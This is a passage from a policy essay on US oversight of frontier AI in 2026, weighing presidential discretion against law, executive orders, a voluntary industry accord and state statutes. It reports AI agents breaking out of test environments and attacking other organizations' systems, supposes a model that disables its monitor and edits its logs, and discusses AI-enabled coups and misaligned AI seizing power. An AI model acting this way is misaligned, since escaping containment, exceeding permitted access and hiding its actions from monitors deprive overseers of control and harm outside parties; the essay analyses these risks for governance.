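Stopping a training run is even harder. Export controls on a model might slow its developer by locking out foreign staff, as the June letter briefly did. A president might also try to use the Defense Production Act to send a company's chips elsewhere. Nobody has tested whether these laws allow a president to go that far, and a company would surely sue.

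Information is easier to get if officials know what to ask for. The FTC can send questions, prosecutors can obtain subpoenas and Commerce can survey the industry. But AI developers have no general duty under federal law to report that their systems have escaped control or attacked someone. Publicly traded companies must disclose serious cyber incidents, but that rule covers attacks on a company's own systems, not attacks its AI agents carry out on others.

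The table shows how early the government can act against each harm under federal law. "Before" means the government has a usable power, though it may not notice the danger in time.

| Harm | Closest existing power | When it acts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military relies on an unsafe model | Procurement | Before | Protects only government users |
| A hostile state uses a dangerous American model | Export controls, emergency powers | Before | Doubtful authority over remote access |
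| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | Criminal law, which covers preparation and attempts | Before | Developers have no duty to prevent it |
| A criminal uses AI to hack a company | Computer-crime law | Before, if police discover the plan | Developers have no duty to prevent it |
| A company lies about a model's safety | FTC, SEC | Only after the false claim | Companies can avoid making promises |
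| A company's agents attack another company unprompted | Computer-crime law, private lawsuits | Only after, if at all | Prosecutors must prove human intent |
| A company hides a dangerous incident | FTC questions, subpoenas | Only after somebody suspects it | No general duty to report |
| A company trains a model it cannot control | None clearly applies | Not at all | No power to inspect or stop training |

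## Whether one leader's judgment can replace rules

Congress could close most of the gaps in existing law by giving the president more power, such as the power to halt a training run. Trump goes further, saying AI needs only a strong and smart president. Whether that could work depends on how one person would prevent harm and which parts of the job a rule would do better.

### The case for discretion

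Alexander Hamilton made the best argument for leaving decisions to one person in *The Federalist 70* (1788), where he defended the new Constitution's single president against people who wanted two executives, or one who needed a council's consent. He wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" come more easily to one man than to a group. He called an energetic executive essential for protecting the country from attack, and recalled how often the Roman republic had to "take refuge in the absolute power of a single man".

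This applies well to AI. A way around a model's safeguards can spread online within hours, while Congress can take years to pass a law. Secrecy can also be useful, since a public hearing on how a model could help someone build a biological weapon might reveal information that would help them do it.

Rules also go out of date. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers had to add the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. A computing threshold like the one in Biden's reporting rule becomes a worse guide to danger whenever developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, and a company can train a model just below it. A president who judges each model by what it can do avoids both problems.

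Hamilton also argued that when a council makes a bad decision, its members can blame one another, and voters cannot tell whom to punish. A president who has called himself the only guardrail could hardly blame a regulator for a disaster.

But Hamilton was arguing in Federalist No. 70 about who should carry out the laws, not whether to have them. He wanted one person to do it instead of several, and one of his reasons for wanting an energetic executive was the "steady administration" of the laws. He thought a large legislature was better suited to "deliberation and wisdom", and wrote that speed in a legislature is "oftener an evil than a benefit". Even the Roman dictator normally served for six months at most, to deal with a particular emergency. No. 70 is a good argument for letting a president act fast under a law on frontier AI, but a weak one for having no such law.

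### What a human safeguard has to do

To work as a safeguard, a person must:

1. learn of the danger;
2. understand it;
3. have the authority to act;
4. act in time;
5. be willing to act;
6. be correctable when wrong.

A president who fails at any one of the first five lets the harm through. If failures were independent, a president who managed each of the five nine times out of ten would stop 59% of dangers, and one who managed each eight times out of ten would stop 33%. These success rates are invented, and an attentive president would probably manage several together, which would raise the share of dangers stopped. Still, being strong and smart mostly helps with understanding and willingness, and does little for the other three.

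**Learning of the danger.** The July attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a company recognizing a danger late. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs, some of them weeks before the attack, that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and only later understood that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

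OpenAI needed weeks even though it had all the records. A president who hears about such things from the company will usually hear later. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a government review of models awaiting release would not have covered it. The government could look for trouble itself, but CISA, the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks, lost staff in the year before the attack. *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA was preparing to hire again by June 2026.

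Even a clever president needs someone to test a model to find out what it can do. In the federal government, this is mainly the job of a small Commerce Department center, long called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the center still had no permanent leader.

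Few people in Washington defend that budget. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that the experts it needs can easily earn more in industry. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to write the center into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, though his bill provides $20 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports both men's remarks). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an adequate center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up. The present budget is between a fifteenth and a seventh of that annual cost.

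*The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the administration has also dismissed hundreds of the outside experts who advised federal agencies as volunteers. But the White House told the AP that Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks. One of his recent remarks suggests he needs that advice. On 29 July he told a reporter that China "has virtually no controls" on AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*), although China had by then required security assessments for public AI services for almost three years.

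**Authority and timing.** A president has considerable authority over a single company but no clear power to inspect or stop AI training. A president can act quickly, with what Hamilton called "dispatch", as when the June export letter took two models off the market in one evening. But officials were acting on a tip from another company, and they can't count on getting one every time.

A rule can work even when nobody in the White House has noticed a problem. A law requiring companies to contain their AI agents during tests and report escapes, for example, would apply at all times. Some companies would still break it, and inspectors could miss violations.

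**Willingness.** On the day he talked about China, Trump also said of AI, "We're looking at controls". Less than seven weeks later he called the danger a hoax. Information released in between, including OpenAI's admission that it had missed warnings, made the July attack look worse. Trump may have changed his mind for other reasons, such as the economy or irritation with Amodei, but apparently not because of new evidence that AI was safe.

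It is also unclear how much the president decides himself. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes advisers competing for control of AI policy. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to its models. Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, kept pushing demands friendlier to industry. Every president delegates, but the more his advisers decide, the further the arrangement moves from Hamilton's idea of a single accountable person in charge.

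Hamilton thought a single executive was safe partly because the public could easily discover his mistakes. Mistakes about AI have become harder for the public to discover. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that it had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing its test results, and asked it to let the center publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). More members of Congress began asking about the issue in August. The halt may not have been total, since NIST, the center's parent institute, still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But in November the AP reported that publication had stopped and that the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally.

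Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold findings to please the industry. Others told the AP that being close to Trump could bring the center prominence and money, which is plausible for an office this small. Both could happen, but a richer center that publishes nothing would help the president more than anyone trying to check him. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept what AI produces on "institutional faith".

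Courts restrain a president who does too much about AI far better than one who does too little. A company can sue when the government punishes it, as Anthropic did. But if a president wrongly does nothing, usually nobody can make him act. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

### The next president

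A safeguard that consists of one president's judgment lasts only until that president leaves office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that Trump eliminated Biden's AI policies "immediately upon returning to office", and his successor can do the same to Trump's policies in January 2029. Companies can't plan around safety demands that may vanish or reverse every four years, and a company that dislikes a demand can wait for the next president.

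Congress can repeal laws too, but this takes both houses and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Even the America First Policy Institute, a Trump ally, wants Congress to authorize the testing center. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says this would guard the center's mission "against political turnover".

The objection should trouble Trump's supporters most, because even if they trust him with AI, every later president will inherit whatever discretion he establishes, including presidents they detest. Elections also constrain Trump less than they did the president Hamilton described, who could seek re-election without limit. The Twenty-second Amendment bars Trump from another term, so voters who dislike his AI policy can punish only his party.

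### What the leader stands to gain

A president who benefits from rapid AI development is a poor guardrail. Economic growth now depends heavily on the AI build-out, and the government takes a cut of Nvidia's sales to China, so any president has reasons to avoid bad news about AI.

AI companies and their executives have also courted Trump. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political group in 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donated to Trump's White House ballroom. A White House page promoting the AI Action Plan quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang: "America's unique advantage that no country could possibly have is President Trump."

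A more personal case involves the Trump family's crypto company. In May 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI, chose the company's digital currency to make a $2 billion investment. The same month, the administration agreed to give the United Arab Emirates much greater access to advanced AI chips. Nobody has shown that one depended on the other, and the White House denies any conflict of interest.

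Passing a law would not end the industry's influence, because members of Congress take its money too. But anyone who wants to weaken a law has to persuade a majority of Congress, mostly in public, rather than one leader who can decide at their own discretion.

### Concentrated control as a danger in itself

So far the worry has been that a president would fail to stop someone else's AI from doing harm. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry about the person in charge. Anyone who seizes power illegally has always needed many helpers, including soldiers, police officers and officials, and any of them can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, a small group might no longer need them. The report describes three ways this could happen:

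- *Open loyalty.* A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader and not the law.
- *Secret loyalty.* Somebody inside an AI company trains a model to look law-abiding while serving that person. Because models help to build their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and end up in systems that armies and governments use.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people control models far better than anyone else's, and use huge numbers of copies to plan, hack and design weapons.

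People who carry out a president's orders have sometimes restrained him, which an AI system trained to obey him would not do. In 1974, with Richard Nixon close to resigning, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear launch order. Law professor Jack Goldsmith mentions the episode in *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, published in Executive Functions, though historians dispute the details.

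Presidential discretion makes these dangers harder to resist, though it does not create them by itself. A company that needs the president's goodwill to sell its models would struggle to refuse a request for a model loyal to the president. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Both uses would be valuable to someone planning a coup, though that does not mean anyone in the Pentagon was planning one.

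Dispersed control has its own dangers. If hundreds of groups have the most capable models, one of them may use its model to make a biological weapon, and more competitors usually means more pressure to cut corners. Hamilton similarly thought a small group could do more harm than one man, because its members pool their influence while the public watches each of them less closely. Trump's supporters can add that the unelected heads of AI companies could also plot a coup, and that a weak president would leave them freer to try.

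Davidson and colleagues want companies to share access to the best AI systems with several independent institutions rather than with everybody, train models to refuse to help with a coup, and let outsiders check for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. These measures would spread control among a few accountable bodies. That seems like the right goal, although nobody knows how to reliably detect a well-hidden loyalty.

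In a comment on the report, one reader on the forum LessWrong argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, since they could not easily use other humans to keep it in check. This would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. If so, concentrating power adds to the risk that a strong president is supposed to control.

### Madison's auxiliary precautions

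James Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788), published five weeks before Hamilton's essay, that a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself. He called dependence on the people the "primary" control on government but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". His remedy was to divide power between branches, and between the states and the federal government, so that each official had a personal interest in resisting the others.

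A strong president might control the AI companies, but Trump's position doesn't address what would control the president. When The New York Times asked him in January 2026 whether anything limited his global powers, he answered, "My own morality. My own mind." Madison would not have accepted that answer from anyone, because he designed his system for people who are not angels. He did not want a weak president either, and wrote that the executive might need strengthening against the legislature. Federalist No. 51, his essay, and Federalist No. 70, Hamilton's, together support an energetic president who acts within limits that other people enforce.

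A second check stops more dangers but also blocks more safe models. If a regulator joins the president who stops 59% of dangers, and independently stops the same share, together they stop 83%. But if either can block a model, and each wrongly blocks one safe model in ten, together they block 19% of safe models, which is the delay that advocates of racing fear. And if both rely on the same company report, and it arrives only half the time, they can't stop more than half of the dangers, however good they are. A second check helps most when it has its own source of information, such as evaluators inside the company.

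### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The United States relies on a single person's judgment in one area, the use of nuclear weapons. Only the president can order their use, and no president needs permission from Congress. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this arrangement to Harry Truman. In August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his commanders not to drop another atomic bomb without his explicit approval. The National Security Council made presidential control official policy in 1948. John F. Kennedy saw no logical reason for the arrangement and remarked that "History had given him this power."

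A leader's judgment also depends on the information he is given, as Truman's experience shows. He learned of the bomb project only on becoming president in April 1945. In a memo for Truman's first full briefing, the project's director, General Leslie Groves, took for granted that the United States would use the bomb on Japan. In July the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the order to use it. Truman could have stopped it, but the people who built the weapon had framed the choice before he learned of it. Knight-Boyle thinks this is probably why Truman later took control.

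Rules surround nearly everything except the final decision:

- *Statutes.* Within a year of Truman's order, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, as Kos and Gibbons (2025), in *A Sobering Duty*, note. It put the weapons program under a civilian commission. The president's power to have civilian agencies hand weapons to the military still rests on a statute, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020).
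- *Custody.* A civilian agency designs and maintains the warheads. At least two people must act together at each step of a launch, and locks keep warheads from detonating without a code. PolicyRisk, an online reference work, describes both precautions.
- *Information.* Perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president's decision, by the estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). They detect attacks, carry orders and help to prevent accidental or unauthorized use.
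- *Oversight.* Congress funds the arsenal every year, and from 1946 to 1977 a joint committee of both houses supervised it.

None of this protects against a bad order from the president. Goldsmith points out that the designers of the launch system wanted speed and proof of the president's identity, and did not build it to stop an irrational command. In a poll cited by Knight-Boyle, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that some members of Congress have introduced bills to limit first strikes. The usual defense of sole authority is that a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Decisions about AI rarely have to be that quick, since a government can spend weeks deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

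The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the technologies have different owners. The government owns every American nuclear weapon, and none goes off as long as the president gives no order and the locks work. Private companies build, train and run AI without asking the president, so they carry on if no order comes. A president could ignore the nuclear arsenal for a month with little harm, but if the president is the only guardrail on AI, ignoring it for a month would leave it with none. AI can also be copied and downloaded, unlike warheads.

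Nuclear power plants are a closer match because private companies own most of them. Since 1954 a company has needed a federal license to build and run one. Critics blame the regulator for making new reactors so slow and costly to build that hardly anyone does. Trump agrees, and in May 2025 he ordered the regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, but he kept the license requirement.

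## The voluntary measures adopted in place of rules

An AI company needs no federal license to train or release a model, and the Trump administration has not tried to introduce one. But it has adopted more guardrails than the September posts suggest. In June 2026 it created a government review for powerful new models, and in September it got six companies to promise safety controls and outside audits. Companies can refuse to take part in either measure.

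### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the June order on the 2nd, with no livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order itself, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is almost entirely about cybersecurity. Its review of new models works like this:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how good a model is at hacking.
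2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director has to consult other officials, but the decision is the director's.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
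5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which could use such a model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before hackers do.

Secrecy helps because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it evenly, and developers learn their results only when officials think it appropriate.

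The review is also narrow. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a virus but was mediocre at hacking. The benchmark measures what a model can do, while Amodei's worry about the July attack was mostly about what the agents were inclined to do.

Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer the government three days and still be within the order's terms. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release.

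The order sets no penalty for a company that declines the review, and it rules out using the review as a basis for mandatory licensing or "preclearance". But that clause doesn't limit the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a license requirement on Anthropic, which had refused to pause a release. Companies therefore have good reason to think that refusing a government request can have serious consequences.

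PPC Land describes Trump's order as a full circle, since he had revoked Biden's on his first day back in office. This is only partly right, because Biden's order required developers to report their test results, while Trump's review is voluntary. But a company that cooperates with the review gives officials the model itself, which is more useful than the company's account of it.

The agencies had 60 days to design the review. According to a post on Alex Goryachev's personal blog, *White House AI safety framework agent accountability*, the finished version dates from early August, and four companies had reviewed the rules.

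The order has more force where it instructs federal agencies, because those instructions don't need any company's consent. It told CISA to speed up the defense of civilian government networks and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury and voluntary for companies, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

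### The stalled order on self-regulation

The administration also drafted an order for an industry self-regulatory body, but press reports in August 2026 described it as stalled. The best-known American body of this kind is FINRA, a private organization that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. FINRA has this power because federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to join it, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An executive order could not have required AI companies to join such a body, but a voluntary one could at least have written a single set of standards for the industry, which it still lacks.

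### The Accord's four layers

On 29 September, fifteen days after the posts, Trump had the heads of the industry to lunch at the White House. That morning he had promised again not to "stifle" AI, and the Associated Press took him to be ruling out guardrails. By evening he had published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported, the signers besides Trump were:

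- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX

Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, met Trump that day.

The text is one page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it, including the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises four layers of control.

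The Accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them all in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
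| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer is broader than the June order. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and it applies during training, so it includes models that a company never releases, like the one behind the July attack. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the wording on hacking to a series of incidents at the companies. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed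 tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

The weak point of the Accord's audits is that they assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designs a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to escape a test, and the auditor confirms that it catches half, the control is operating as intended. Financial auditors, by contrast, compare a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write.

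For now, each company sets its own minimum standards. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could fix this. Each company is also supposed to hire an auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and its board committee may meet before there is much to review.

In his essay, Amodei had asked for considerably more, including employee-like access for outside evaluators. The Accord asks a company only to "partner with" an auditor and doesn't specify what the auditor may see. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was much happier with it and credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility".

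### "Morally binding"

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and none of the four layers comes with a penalty. A company that hired no auditor would risk embarrassment and the president's anger. Trump also likened the document to a constitution and stressed that he had signed it "as president", in remarks quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. His signature adds prestige but can't turn a private promise into law.

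The promise may still have some legal force through the rules on deception, which would apply to a company that falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit, but not to one that openly abandoned the Accord.

None of the layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or share them with the government. Zuckerberg said, "We're going to have all of our boards of directors independently review the reports" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). Secrecy weakens the Accord even for companies that want to comply with it. In a trust dilemma, a company will hold back if it is confident that its rivals are doing so, but it can't get that confidence from audits its rivals keep private.

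On the day of the signing, Trump said he would name an overseer and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The job seems to have gone to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who has tried to drive Anthropic out of government work. Anthropic has to discuss its safety controls with him and might reasonably hesitate to volunteer bad news.

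### The new name

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Basu reports that Trump also called on Congress to put the new term into law. He needs Congress for that because an executive order can't amend a statute.

The legal definition therefore has not changed. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that people set. This is broad enough to include a spam filter. Laws that use the term apply to the same systems as they did in August, and the name change did not alter any company's duties.

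The new name makes arguments harder to follow. Researchers use "superintelligence" for the far more powerful AI that the race argument is about. In federal usage the term now also covers the chatbot on America.gov, which the government launched that day to help people find public services. A member of Congress who wants to ban superintelligence will have to explain that the ban would not apply to the chatbot.

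### A fault found a week before launch

Suppose one of the six companies plans to release a model in seven days, and a rival is due to release one soon after. The outside auditor discovers that the first company's model sometimes switches off the program that monitors it and then edits the logs when a task is hard.

Under the Accord, the auditor reports this to the board committee. The committee is supposed to make sure the problem is fixed, and the Accord mentions resolving problems "promptly", but it does not require a fix before the launch or a committee meeting that week. The chief executive or the board can postpone the release, as they could before the Accord existed. The auditor can object or resign, but whether it may warn outsiders depends on its contract with the company paying it. At Meta, Zuckerberg could also replace directors who tried to stop a launch, because he controls most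 of the shareholder votes.

The June order helps only if the model is good enough at hacking to count as a covered frontier model and the company has joined the review. If both conditions were met and the trusted partners received the model three weeks before launch, the government's time to test the model ended then, two weeks before the auditor found anything. Officials would have been measuring the model's hacking skill and could easily have missed what it does to its own logs. The order doesn't require the company to send them the auditor's report.

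If someone told officials anyway, they would still have no power under the order to stop the launch. They could telephone the company's chief executive, which might well be enough. They could also send an export letter like the one Anthropic received in June, but a company able to screen out foreign users could still launch in the United States.

Under both schemes, only people inside the company have to know about a fault, and only the company can stop the release. State or European law might require a report, depending on the fault. A federal rule could address this with little burden by requiring the auditor to notify the government of any serious finding within a day, and the company to wait for its board committee's approval before release. The main drawback would be false alarms, since an auditor who is afraid of blame tends to report everything. Even so, a delay of a week or two would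 do little to reduce a lead of several months.

### How well earlier pledges held

The Accord resembles an earlier set of promises. Seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, according to Longterm Wiki's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting model parameters from theft and reporting publicly on what the models can do.

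*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model parameters, where the average was 17% and eleven companies got zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company might guard its models very well and say nothing about it. Secrecy about security is often sensible, so the scores for protecting parameters are probably too low. But a promise that outsiders cannot check is of little use to the public, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they keep their commitments in a form that others can verify. The Accord does not require this. A high score does not guarantee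 safety either. OpenAI had the highest score, and about a year later its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Companies have kept some later pledges late or only in part. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Most did, but xAI produced only a draft, then missed its own deadline for the final version. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model, saying the release was experimental. Neither lapse caused any known harm, but both happened when a company was in a hurry.

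Other industries have used voluntary measures for longer. American chemical companies launched Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but for years the program had no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved more slowly than nonmembers. One likely reason is that membership gave poor performers a good reputation without requiring them to improve.

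The nuclear industry did much better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the institute presented each plant's rating to a room full of chief executives, who knew that another bad accident could put them all out of business. AI executives have a similar interest in one another's safety, since a disaster at any of the six companies would lead to regulation of the rest.

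But the nuclear institute had a federal regulator behind it. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the company to change. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Only after the shutdown did the institute's criticism help push out the company's top executives. The AI companies have borrowed inspections and reports to the board from this kind of system, but no commission can shut down a model.

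### Compliance since September

It is too early to know whether the six companies will keep the Accord, because the first deadlines fall on 31 December. Rugaber and colleagues point out that some companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form, so part of the Accord will look like a success whatever happens. Companies that have to build something new will be more informative cases.

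There is some evidence of voluntary restraint, though it is hard to credit to the Accord. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing. Altman said on television that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is a problem for the Accord's second layer in particular, because OpenAI already had people who noticed the danger but lacked the power to make executives listen.

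A dispute over cryptography research in December shows the limits of voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic had used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography and had told the government. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. Two days earlier, the task force and the Accord's signers had repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies seem to have behaved responsibly, and they may even be right that the research should continue, but the decision was still theirs and not the government's.

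### Arguments for relying on agreement

Speed is the clearest advantage of voluntary measures. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and 17 days later six rival companies had signed a commitment to outside audits. Congress could not have passed a law in that time, and a law written in September might have locked in testing methods that nobody yet knows to be good. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the AP that the Accord balances regulation with the latitude needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

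Agreements can also get the government things it has no legal right to demand. No statute gives the NSA a general right to examine an unreleased model, but the June order lets a willing company hand one over. Engineers may speak more freely to officials who can't fine them. On the day of the Accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*), presumably in part for these reasons.

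Critics answer that cooperation fails where it is most needed. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the harm. The point about the race is the strongest, because the Accord does not change a company's incentives. A company that signs it and postpones a launch can still lose customers to a rival that launches anyway.

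Supporters can reply that the Accord is a step toward rules, since it includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Voluntary standards have often become law after companies showed that they were workable, and it is easier to impose a duty on companies that already perform it. The 2023 commitments were also followed by compulsory reporting, but that ended when Trump returned to office. The Accord's drafters did not specify who would decide when to make the steps law, and Trump told reporters on the day he signed it that the companies should police themselves.

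## How rule-making was drawn to Washington

While the federal government relied on promises that companies could break, some states were passing laws with fines attached. Trump has tried to stop these laws since December 2025, and his main argument is that they could make the United States lose the race with China. He wants preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A president can't preempt much state law without Congress, which has so far refused.

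Trump set out his argument in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and concludes that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Fifty states could produce fifty sets of rules, and a start-up that needs lawyers for each of them has less money for engineers. Supporters add that Chinese companies deal with one national government, which is broadly true, although Shanghai and Shenzhen have their own AI regulations.

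### What California and New York require

How strong the argument is depends on what the state laws require. The two that matter most for frontier models are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law about a week after Trump's order, once legislators had agreed to make it similar to California's.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
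| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, if they earn over $500 million a year | Nearly the same companies |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Who gets the reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator |
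| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws aim to prevent catastrophes, which California's SB 53 defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A company writes its own safety plan, as it does under the Accord, but it has to publish the plan, and the state can fine the company for breaking it. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

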